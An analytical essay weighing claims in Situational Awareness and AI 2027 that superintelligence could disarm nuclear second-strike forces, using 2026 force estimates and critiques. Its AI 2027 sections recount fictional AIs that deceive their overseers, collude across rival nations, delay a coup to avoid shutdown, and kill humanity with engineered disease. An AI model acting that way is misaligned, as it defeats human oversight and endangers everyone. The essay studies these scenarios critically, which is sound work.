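# What Situational Awareness and AI 2027 claim about defeating nuclear second-strike forces

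## The two texts and the forces they discuss

*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. *AI 2027* is a narrative scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Readers often cite both for the idea that a country with sufficiently advanced AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival, and that nuclear deterrence would then stop working. Judging that idea requires knowing how nuclear weapons survive an attack, what nuclear forces each large power has, and what kind of writing the two texts are.

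### How nuclear forces survive

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat depends on having weapons left after the attack. A state that kept its whole arsenal at two airfields could lose it all in an hour, and a rival who knew this would have little reason to fear retaliation. In a crisis, the state would also be tempted to fire early rather than lose its weapons on the ground. Strategists therefore look beyond the size of an arsenal to the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons a state can still fire after an attack on its arsenal.

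*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* warn of a disarming first strike, meant to destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. The strike would have to eliminate every weapon because even a few surviving missiles could destroy cities. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, lead a team that publishes regular estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China keeps missile launchers in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas. Their judgement concerns present-day technology, which *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* expect AI to transform.

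A ballistic-missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that American patrols last 77 days on average and that one lasted 140. Hiding protects a submarine only at sea. In harbour it is a large target in a known location, so the number on patrol matters more than the size of the fleet.

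The land equivalent is the road-mobile launcher, a truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile and survives by moving and hiding. Commercial satellite images show its garrison, but an attacker needs to know where the truck is now.

Missiles in silos, which are hardened shafts in the ground, can do neither. Anyone with satellite pictures can count them. Their number gives them some protection, because an attacker must use at least one weapon on every silo. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) defends America's missile fields on this ground, arguing that they would absorb a nearly prohibitive share of an enemy's best forces. Heritage is a conservative think tank that argues for keeping these missiles, but the logic does not depend on its politics.

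The other protection is launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, so that the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's published deterrence policy of 2024 lists reliable data on a ballistic-missile launch against the country among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and that Russian missiles in silos and on submarines stand ready to fire within minutes. China may be moving toward launch on warning too. The Pentagon sees China's new silos and early-warning satellites, probably five by early 2025, as signs of that intention. In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered a launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues caution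 that none of this proves a formal change of policy, since the same equipment would help China disperse its forces in a crisis.

All of these methods depend on nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, links and procedures by which leaders detect an attack and order a launch. Even a submarine that an enemy cannot find is no use for retaliation if its own leaders cannot reach it. In Russia, as far as outsiders know, three men hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. One of the other two must co-sign the president's order. Russia also keeps a regiment of missiles without warheads, which Kristensen and colleagues believe are meant to transmit launch codes if the ordinary channels fail.

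China, by contrast, keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from its missiles. Their release is controlled by the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party runs the armed forces. Analysts describe six stages of alert between everyday readiness and a formal order to fire. This arrangement guards against accidents and disobedience, but it relies on the assumption that an attack would follow weeks of rising tension, leaving time to mount the warheads on missiles. An attacker able to strike without a visible crisis would undercut that assumption.

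In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. They also assume that AI's main role in nuclear command today is in support work, such as maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than in launch decisions or targeting.

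### Who has what in 2026

The figures below come from the three surveys by Kristensen and colleagues that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* publishes as its Nuclear Notebook. The figures for Russian and Chinese mobile launchers and silos are sums of the separate missile types listed in two tables, one in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and one in *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*.

| | Ballistic-missile submarines | Missiles they can carry | Road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | Silos for intercontinental missiles |
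|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 280 | none | 450, of which 400 loaded |
| Russia | 13 | 208 | 198 | 126 |
| China | 6 | 72 | 132, plus an unknown number of a new type | about 340, many of them still empty |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also lists 14 American submarines with 20 missiles each. *Current status*, a page on an independent website that tracks Russian strategic forces, lists the same 13 Russian submarines and 198 mobile launchers for January 2026, but its figures for missiles in silos add up to only 112, against the 126 silos in the table. Confidence in these counts is highest for the United States, which publishes the most. It is falling for Russia because the New START treaty, under which the two countries used to exchange data, expired in February 2026. It is lower still for China, where the Pentagon believes more than 100 of the 320 newest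 silos have been loaded, but Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading.

The United States keeps all its land-based nuclear missiles in silos, although a commission set up by Congress urged it in 2023 to consider adding road-mobile ones. A new way of finding mobile launchers would therefore threaten the Russian and Chinese forces but not the American one. The United States would be hurt badly if an adversary found a new way to locate submarines, since its own carry roughly 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads. Eight to ten of its 14 boats are usually at sea, and four or five of those are on hard alert, meaning they are in position and ready to fire.

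China, by contrast, relies mainly on trucks and tunnels rather than submarines to help its nuclear forces survive an attack. Kristensen and colleagues describe its submarine patrols as intermittent, meaning that it does not always have a boat at sea. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 show four of its six missile submarines at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard, so none was at sea that day. An attacker would also have to deal with some 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach Guam. The estimate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assumes that about a third of these launchers have a nuclear role, but the missile comes in nuclear and conventional versions, and an attacker could not safely ignore any of the launchers.

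Russia is the hardest case because it has a large submarine fleet and a large mobile force, as well as missiles it can launch within minutes. A method that could disarm China would not necessarily work against Russia. Yet Russia gets the least attention in the two texts. In the essay where Aschenbrenner discusses nuclear forces, the rival is China throughout, and he mentions present-day Russia only in a remark about Putin's advance in Eastern Europe. The race in *AI 2027* is also between an American company and a Chinese one.

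### An argument and a story

Aschenbrenner writes in the first person, as an advocate. His nuclear passage is part of an essay arguing that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence before China does, and that they will lose their advantage unless AI companies improve their security very soon. He also wants a comfortable lead for the sake of safety, so that the leader can slow down at dangerous moments, and he hopes America will offer its rivals a deal once the outcome is clear. Much of his case rests on the military stakes. His programme seems more urgent the more decisive superintelligence looks in war, which is a reason to read his military claims with care but doesn't refute them. He concedes in passing that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down.

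AI 2027 has five named authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a partly successful AI forecast in 2021. Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competitive record, Thomas Larsen has worked on AI safety research and policy, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material to make it engaging, and the team credits him with the fun parts. A striking phrase in the narrative may therefore reflect his rewriting more than the forecast.

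AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent. Its authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. The American project continues in the race ending and pauses to get its systems under control in the slowdown ending. The authors added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They say they recommend neither ending and aim for predictive accuracy.

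AI 2027 calls its own forecasting an "impossible task" and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war in 2027. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research and the forecast becomes much less certain. The pace described for 2027 is roughly a median guess, and AI 2027 considers it plausible that events run up to five times slower or faster. The better-grounded part, up to the end of 2026, does not discuss nuclear deterrence.

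### Superintelligence, explosions and leads

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Aschenbrenner pictures it as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human counterpart, working on new technology day and night. In both texts, superintelligence results from an intelligence explosion, which is rapid AI progress caused by AI doing AI research.

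AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with what it calls a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 takes to be about half of current progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. Faster research can still run into diminishing returns. If ordinary research would reach that point after five to ten years, research with a multiplier of 100 would reach it after 18 to 37 days. An intelligence explosion in this sense compresses years of research into weeks, and may well level off afterwards.

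An industrial explosion is a separate event in which physical production grows very fast once AI and robots do the work of building factories. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. The distinction matters for nuclear forces because some of the proposed methods are mainly software, while others need enormous numbers of drones or interceptors, which factories would first have to build.

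The lead is the time by which one country's AI is ahead of its rival's. In AI 2027, DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's best by about six months in mid-2026. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would be healthy. Both texts give the lead in calendar time, so its value depends on how fast AI is improving. Six months is a modest advantage at the ordinary pace of research, but during an intelligence explosion it could be the difference between AI that roughly matches human experts and AI far beyond them. Even then, turning a lead in AI into sensors, drones or missile defences takes further time.

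### Who speaks, how firmly and with what reason

Because the two texts are so different, how much weight to give a sentence depends on three things. One is who is speaking. In Aschenbrenner's essays, it is nearly always Aschenbrenner. In the AI 2027 scenario, it may be the narrator, a character, or the authors in a note or explanatory box. When Chinese officials in the story discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, AI 2027 predicts that officials would have that conversation, not that an invasion would work.

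How firmly the texts state their claims varies just as much. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence "will be" the most powerful weapon ever developed, but he calls very high growth rates only "plausible". People who quote the texts tend to leave out such hedges.

A step is argued if the text supports it with a reason, a number or a precedent, and asserted if it doesn't. Aschenbrenner argues that China could outbuild America in data centres, noting that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He asserts, with a "perhaps", that mosquito-sized drones carrying poison might one day kill every member of an enemy nation, but he doesn't explain how anyone would build, power or steer them. Either kind of step may be right or wrong, but only an argued step comes with support that a critic can check.

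## What Situational Awareness says

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat nuclear forces. The argument is five sentences and a short conclusion in "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of Situational Awareness about competition with China. It has no footnotes, although the chapter has nine on China's chips, models and algorithms.

Before the chapter turns to nuclear weapons, Aschenbrenner argues that a country can fall behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth and make up for it elsewhere. He thinks superintelligence is different because billions of automated scientists would speed up every kind of weapons research at once. He expects a century of military progress to fit into less than a decade, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years does on a battlefield.

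He makes related claims in an earlier chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level). He predicts an overwhelming military advantage, suggests that "some superhuman hacking scheme" might deactivate enemy forces, and imagines invulnerable laser-based missile defences. He compares an army without superintelligence to a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets. But he leaves out submarines and mobile launchers, and refers readers to the later chapter for the argument. His case about nuclear forces therefore depends on the five sentences.

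### Four ways to disarm a rival

Aschenbrenner first writes that improved sensor networks and analysis could locate even the quietest current submarines, and adds in brackets, "similarly for mobile missile launchers". He doesn't name a type of sensor or explain what the analysis would look for. He discusses only finding today's submarines, not those a worried rival might build. An attacker would also have to keep track of each submarine and have a weapon close enough to sink it before it fired. The point about mobile launchers deserves more attention than he gives it, because China relies mainly on truck-mounted missiles and tunnels.

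*Situational Awareness* also says that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones, stealthier than today's, could slip behind enemy lines and secretly "locate, sabotage, and decapitate" the rival's nuclear forces. In nuclear strategy, decapitation means killing the leaders who can order a launch, or cutting them off from their weapons. The argument depends heavily on the drones, since sensors only find weapons and missile defence only deals with those already fired. Yet Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the drones would get there, what would power them, or what a mouse-sized machine would do to a missile in a tunnel. Destroying a submarine at sea would take some other weapon, and he doesn't mention one. He also thinks other countries could use the method. In *The Project*, a chapter on a future government AI programme, he lists stealthy drone swarms among the threats to the American deterrent.

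According to Situational Awareness, missile defence would stop whatever the rival managed to fire. As a precedent, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which, by his account, Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" (his quotation marks) of 300 missiles. He adds that after an industrial explosion, robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Russia's silos, trucks and submarines can hold about 530 long-range missiles, so 2,000 interceptors for each would come to more than a million, which fits his earlier remark about "millions of missile interceptors". But the industrial explosion would have to happen first. Without it, he has only the Iranian precedent, and a defence that stopped 99% of 530 missiles would let about five through.

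Finally, Aschenbrenner points to unknown scientific and technological paradigms, with "remotely deactivating all the nukes" as his example. He doesn't explain how this could be done. In a reply, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib object that nuclear weapons are not networked and so can't be hacked directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. They also warn against assuming that an AI can do anything, however difficult. That warning applies more to remote deactivation than to the rest of the passage, but Aschenbrenner presents new paradigms as an extra, and his argument doesn't depend on them.

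### From "could" to "no contest"

Aschenbrenner becomes more confident as the passage goes on. He begins by saying that it "seems likely" that the advantage would be great enough to take out a rival's nuclear deterrent preemptively. He uses "could" when describing the sensors, the drones and the robot factories. Then he writes, "It would simply be no contest." He claims that the leader could obliterate a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own, and that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance". Some of this shift is only grammatical, since "would" is the natural word for a situation that does not exist yet. But he drops "likely" without adding evidence or a probability estimate to justify the change.

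Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. One country reaches superintelligence months or years before its rival. Argued, in earlier chapters from trends in computing power and algorithms, and in this one from China's ability to build or steal what it needs.
2. Superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years. Argued, from the number and speed of the automated researchers.
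3. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology decides wars. Argued, from the Gulf War.
4. Better sensors can find submarines and mobile launchers. Asserted.
5. Small drones can sabotage nuclear weapons and strike at the people who command them. Asserted.
6. Missile defence can stop the missiles that remain. Argued in part, from Israel's defence against Iran and from the expected output of robot factories.
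7. Unknown technologies may disarm the rival in some other way. Asserted.
8. The attacker can do all this before the rival fires, hides its weapons better or changes its launch procedures. Aschenbrenner doesn't state this step, but his conclusion needs it.

The general claims about AI and technology have the strongest support, and the claims about nuclear forces have the weakest. The passage still makes a good case for a weaker claim than "no contest". The methods of attack need not be perfect, because missile defence can stop some of the missiles they miss. If an attack destroyed 95% of Russia's 530 missiles and a defence stopped 95% of the rest, about 27 missiles would survive the attack and one or two would get through. That would greatly change the balance of power, but the attacker would still suffer significant casualties, since a single missile can carry several warheads. The attack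 and the defence might also fail together, because both depend on better sensors.

Timing is a bigger problem. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay on a personal blog, Pimpale writes that a state would have to disable its rivals' arsenals simultaneously and avoid unacceptable damage in return. If the drones needed a week to reach their targets, or a guard found one in a missile garrison, the rival would have a warning and a reason to fire. A rival could also prepare years ahead. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a threatened state might give more people the authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. With either measure, killing the leaders would no longer prevent retaliation, but an accidental nuclear war would be more likely. Goldstein and Salib think Aschenbrenner could be right, but that nobody has done the analysis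 needed to tell.

### The Gulf War as a precedent

In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. By Aschenbrenner's account, the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times the manpower of dug-in defenders. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He says the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors and tank sights, better jets and better reconnaissance, and stresses that none of this was "godlike".

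The example helps explain why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "a year or two or three" could be enough. If a century of progress fits into a decade, a lead of two or three years in AI becomes a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons, the same gap as in 1991. Aschenbrenner doesn't spell out this calculation, which holds only if factories and armed forces also turn designs into working weapons ten times faster than usual.

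The Gulf War is a reasonable precedent for conventional war, but it offers little support for the claim about nuclear deterrents because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could still call the war a triumph after losing 31 tanks, but an attacker that overlooked that many nuclear missiles could lose its largest cities.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Stephen Biddle (1996) re-examined the 1991 Gulf War using a semi-official history of the air war and a detailed computer reconstruction of one tank battle. After six weeks of bombing, most of it practically uncontested, about 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles could still fight. The air campaign had destroyed 48% of the tanks on average, but less than 24% of those belonging to the elite Republican Guard. That was enough for the coalition because its ground forces could fight what was left, whereas a disarming strike that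 left half of the enemy's nuclear launchers intact would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

Biddle also disputes that superior technology alone explains the result. The US Marines fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights, larger guns and composite armour of the Army's newer model. They still lost fewer tanks than the Army, even though their opponents included armoured divisions that fought back. Biddle concludes that Iraqi mistakes let the new weapons work almost as well as on a test range. Without those mistakes, he argues, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded prewar forecasts.

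This objection is weaker than it first seems, because superintelligence could provide skill as well as weapons. Aschenbrenner's other historical example, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, involves both. He recalls that Cortés and about 500 Spaniards conquered an Aztec empire of several million, and he credits cunning in strategy and diplomacy along with better technology. But the Aztecs could not have destroyed Spain after losing at home. Russia and China, unlike Iraq, have also designed their nuclear forces to survive an attack by a stronger enemy, so an attacker could not count on finding them badly prepared.

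### A lead of years and a lead of months

Aschenbrenner predicts that a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance. He is less confident about shorter leads, but calls it "plausible" that a lead of mere months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

Situational Awareness argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive because AI could go from roughly human to substantially superhuman in that time. It adds that merely possessing the first superintelligences might be enough, even before their owner had deployed them widely. The Gulf War comparison does not support the claim by itself, because at ten years of progress per calendar year, a six-month lead is worth about five years of weapons development, much less than the gap in 1991.

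Aschenbrenner then lists what such a country might use: hacking that shuts down enemy militaries, smaller drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader and official and their families with instant death, and engineered diseases aimed at particular ethnic groups. These would work by paralysing or terrifying the people who control the arsenal and by threatening the population, not by finding submarines or stopping missiles in flight. Hacking comes closest to a disarming method, if it could reach nuclear command and control. His paragraph appears under the heading about nuclear deterrents but does not mention nuclear weapons. Readers who cite him for the view that a few months' lead would cancel deterrence are combining his boldest conclusion, that deterrence would fail, with his most tentative premise, that such a short lead would be enough.

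Aschenbrenner hedges the claim that a lead of months would be decisive in other chapters too. In *Lock Down the Labs*, on the security of AI companies, even months of lead "could mean" a decisive advantage. In *The Project*, a lead of months is "potentially" decisive. Yet he relies on the claim when he dismisses an international treaty on AI safety as fanciful, mainly because both sides would fear that falling months behind could leave them behind for good. In a footnote he contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. He argues that if a few months of secret work on AI could bring total superiority, cheating would be irresistible. That conclusion follows only if a few months of work could in fact bring such superiority.

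Aschenbrenner's description of a close race also seems to conflict with the claim. When he imagines America only two months ahead, he predicts that both countries would develop extraordinary weapons that repeatedly destabilise deterrence, and that even a narrow win would probably be pyrrhic. The two views are compatible if a decisive advantage requires either a very fast intelligence explosion or a lead longer than two months. He doesn't say how fast the explosion or how long the lead would have to be.

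### Frictions, and time for the rival to act

Aschenbrenner acknowledges frictions and the unknown limits of science, but says that a decisive advantage needs no godlike advances and that a billion superintelligent scientists "will be able to do a lot". This is a fair reply to general scepticism about progress, but it doesn't help much with a physical obstacle that extra researchers cannot change, such as how far a submarine's sound carries through seawater.

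In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner accepts that robots might cause a few years of delay while AI solves the remaining software problems, engineers test machines in the physical world and factories build the first robots by ordinary means. The drones and interceptors in his passage on nuclear forces depend on that kind of production. A delay that affected both countries equally would not remove the leader's advantage, but it would give the rival years to recognize the threat.

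Aschenbrenner also hedges the whole series. In the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he writes that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong, though he still considers it the most likely course of events for the rest of the decade. The defeat of nuclear deterrents belongs mostly to the period after superintelligence arrives, which he has worked out least and leaves for another time.

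Some of his other predictions suggest that the leader's dominance might not be total. He expects missile defences that "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria", which implies that deterrence would recover in between. He also speculates that new kinds of nuclear weapons might multiply the size of arsenals and be delivered undetectably. A rival that acquired such weapons, even a few years after the leader, would have a better second-strike force than any country has today. To keep its dominance, the leader would have to stop the rival from acquiring them.

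Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner warns that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially. The target he discusses in the footnote is an enemy's superintelligence clusters, the data centres that run its most advanced AI, rather than its nuclear arsenal. He expects countries to be tempted to disable these clusters before the enemy gains "a sufficient physical advantage" such as impenetrable missile defence or drone swarms. So on his account, a rival's nuclear weapons still work during the period when the leader has superintelligence but not yet this hardware.

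Gideon Futerman bases an objection on this in *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay written in the summer of 2024. A state that expects to lose its deterrent may attack first, with conventional or nuclear weapons. To rule that out, America would have to gain the ability to defeat China's deterrent before China noticed that America was close. Futerman thinks a project on the scale Aschenbrenner describes could hardly stay hidden unless China failed to understand the importance of AI, in which case there would be much less need to race.

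Aschenbrenner wants America to offer its rivals a deal once it is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. America would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for a regime of nonproliferation and safety rules. China would have to accept that promise even though, if the rest of his argument is right, America would soon be able to disarm it.

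## What AI 2027 says

Aschenbrenner makes his case about nuclear weapons in one passage and in his own voice. *AI 2027* discusses the subject in about ten short passages spread over three years of story, and many of them report what characters, including a habitual liar, ask, believe or claim.

### August 2027: questions in Washington

The first nuclear passage in AI 2027 is set in August 2027. By then AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and the White House has realised that an intelligence explosion is under way. Defence officials start to take seriously ideas that were hypothetical a year earlier. They first ask, "What if AI undermines nuclear deterrence?", and then whether a six-month lead in AI would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwar.

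Neither the officials nor the narrator answers these questions. AI 2027 predicts that fast AI progress will make governments worry about nuclear deterrence, and that could come true even if submarines never become easier to find. The officials ask about a six-month lead, although China is only two months behind in the story. They have reason to expect the gap to grow, since America's AI speeds up research 25-fold and China's only tenfold.

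The President wonders whether it is safe to connect the new AIs to military command-and-control networks. According to a footnote, nobody has connected the latest models yet, though the military has tried older ones for data analysis and surveillance. In this passage, AI 2027 refers to military networks in general and doesn't mention the systems that carry nuclear launch orders.

Later in the same chapter, diplomats ask whether America and China could avoid nuclear war if AI progress threatened to overturn nuclear deterrence. The danger, which Futerman stresses in arguing against Aschenbrenner, is that a state about to lose its deterrent may attack first. The diplomats think a treaty on AI could start from past treaties on nuclear weapons, since large data centres are hard to hide. But Washington would rather extend its lead, and China's approaches to American diplomats fail.

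The White House also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres physically, as a last resort. The obvious target is a zone built at a nuclear power station, which holds more than half of China's AI computing power. *AI 2027* doesn't discuss how a nuclear-armed China would respond, and America doesn't carry out the plan in either ending. The team has since added notes about dates to the website, but the current version still contains the August questions word for word.

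### The race ending: an AI that is wary of nuclear weapons

In October 2027, a committee of company and government representatives must decide what to do about Agent-4, OpenBrain's most advanced AI, which seems to be working against its makers. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-5 is better informed than anyone else in the rest of the story, but the humans shouldn't believe what it tells them.

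In November, Agent-5 tries to persuade the committee to give it more freedom. It says it could then carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race decisively, among other things, and the committee accepts the offer.

The same chapter contains the race ending's boldest statement about what AI could do to a nuclear-armed state. China is now three months behind, and its General Secretary offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. He "understands" that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States easily bring about regime change in China. The choice of "understands" rather than "fears" suggests that the narrator shares his view. But the sentence doesn't mention China's nuclear weapons or explain why they would fail to protect the government. It may refer to a coup organised from outside rather than an attack, since that is how the Chinese government falls in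 the other ending. Either way, AI 2027 asserts the claim without arguing for it.

AI 2027 suggests the opposite in a footnote to its December 2027 section. Superintelligence arrives that month in the scenario, and Agent-5 could already attempt an open coup. It decides against one because humans could probably still switch it off. According to the footnote, colonising space a few years later would lose Agent-5 only a tiny share of the resources it could eventually reach, while a rash move might allow humans to stop it for good. Humans still have the lead in physical capabilities and in "things like access to nuclear weapons".

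This footnote deserves more weight than a line of dialogue because in it AI 2027 explains the AI's reasoning directly to the reader. In the forecast, human nuclear weapons still help to restrain a superintelligence. But the footnote supports only a limited conclusion, because Agent-5 runs in data centres that its opponents own and could shut down, whereas a rival country has its own territory and army. The footnote also does not explain how long nuclear weapons would continue to restrain Agent-5. By late 2029 everyone in the story knows that the AIs would completely overpower humanity if they turned on it, and AI 2027 does not explain what happened to the value of nuclear weapons in between.

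### A warning from a dishonest adviser

The words "nuclear first strike" appear once in the scenario, in the mid-2028 part of the race ending. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons. The list includes drones, robots, hypersonic missiles, interceptors and an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike". Agent-5 promises weapons able to resist whatever China can produce within a few months.

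AI 2027 says that Agent-5 convinces the generals, but not that its warning is true. An earlier footnote says that Agent-5 is dishonest. Agent-5 has also agreed with DeepCent-2, its Chinese counterpart, to support each other's interests against the humans, and the Chinese AIs are making the same argument about America in Beijing. Each side's AI is frightening its own government with the other country's weapons. In response, the American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and bring Agent-5 into the armed forces faster. The warning would have this effect whether or not China could carry out such a strike, and AI 2027 leaves unclear whether China was preparing one.

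AI 2027 predicts in this passage that the warning will sound credible to professional soldiers in 2028. This is a weaker claim than predicting that a disarming first strike would succeed.

AI 2027 makes its most specific proposal for attacking nuclear forces in a footnote to Agent-5's promise. The footnote gives a "very incomplete" list of ideas for weapons, starting with undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines on their own, ready to attack in unison "to neutralize a second-strike". AI 2027 says this might take a few thousand drones.

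In some respects this is more developed than Aschenbrenner's passage, since the drones would sink submarines as well as find them. They would also attack in unison, which addresses Pimpale's point that the attacks must be simultaneous. The footnote doesn't settle whether a drone could follow a submarine for weeks. AI 2027 also doesn't explain its figure of 3,000 drones, which is more than 150 for each of the 19 missile submarines that Russia and China have between them. That many might allow for losses and for searching large areas of ocean.

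Even if the drones worked perfectly, they would not disarm China, the rival in the story, because most of its long-range missiles are on land. The idea matters much more for Russia, Britain and France, and most of all for the United States, but none of these countries is the target in the footnote.

Agent-5 promises weapons for resisting China, but drones that prevent a Chinese second strike would be most useful to an America that intended to strike first. If Chinese leaders learned about the drones, they would have good evidence for the warning from their own AIs.

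The other ideas in the footnote are less directly about nuclear forces:

- Small exploding drones that a few spies could smuggle into a country in large numbers and launch at data centres and military bases from a few kilometres away.
- AI analysis of the vast amount of data that American intelligence already collects, which nearly a million people now work through.
- AI command and control, on the ground that Agent-5 proves to be America's best strategist in every wargame and simulation.
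- AI espionage, including hacking, recruiting sources and interrogation.

Some of these could help against a nuclear arsenal. A military base might house missile trucks, and better analysis of satellite images might show where the trucks had gone. AI 2027 doesn't make either connection. It also calls the entries "ideas", and later chapters never mention anyone building the undersea drones.

### Interceptors, a deal and a biological attack

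AI 2027 describes both countries as full of new weapons by 2029, in its narration rather than through a character. Insect-sized drones can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, and bird-sized drones hunt the insect-sized ones. The weapons also include new interceptors for intercontinental missiles and new missiles that are harder to intercept.

Aschenbrenner expects mass-produced interceptors to win, but in *AI 2027* each advance meets a counter, and the missiles improve too. *AI 2027* gives no numbers and doesn't say whether attack or defence is ahead. The two accounts differ partly because Aschenbrenner imagines that only one country has superintelligence and the factories it makes possible, while in *AI 2027* both countries have very advanced AI and a growing robot industry.

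The arms race ends when America and China agree to stop the buildup and replace their AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. In reality the deal is a compromise between the two AIs to avoid fighting each other, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. The terms described cover the AIs, their chips and the end of the buildup, but not the dismantling of any warheads, so the reader has no reason to think that either arsenal is gone.

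In AI 2027, Consensus-1 defeats humanity in mid-2030. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed to almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and "sailors on submarines".

AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the submarines carry nuclear missiles, but their crews outlive nearly everyone else because they are hidden and cut off, which is how a missile submarine is meant to survive an attack. So the attack doesn't start by destroying the second-strike force, and some of that force may still be intact when most of humanity is dead.

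AI 2027 doesn't explain why nobody retaliates, but its plot suggests several reasons. Early-warning satellites look for missile launches, so they wouldn't detect a disease. The people who could order a launch would die at about the same time as everyone else. The attacker is also the system that both governments had trusted to keep the peace, and its factories already cover much of the planet, so a surviving submarine captain would struggle to find a target worth hitting. These guesses are reasonable, but a critic could fairly ask about the missile crews on duty during the attack, or about the missiles Russia seems to keep for transmitting launch codes.

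It is also unclear how the drones reach the sailors. They might track the submarines underwater or wait until the crews run out of food and surface. Tracking the submarines would be the only successful hunt for them in either ending, and it would happen after humanity had already lost.

### The slowdown ending: nuclear war as a risk of winning

In the other ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and builds less capable AIs whose reasoning people can read. America loses its lead as a result. By December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, and neither side can do decisive damage through hacking.

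America still has five times as much computing power for its project, so China fears that it will soon build up a lead that nobody can overcome. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses. A footnote cites a report arguing that the dynamics of nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first, also apply to advanced AI to some extent. The footnote uses nuclear deterrence as a comparison and makes no claim about what AI would do to nuclear arsenals. Diplomats also discuss creating an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the two governments reach no agreement.

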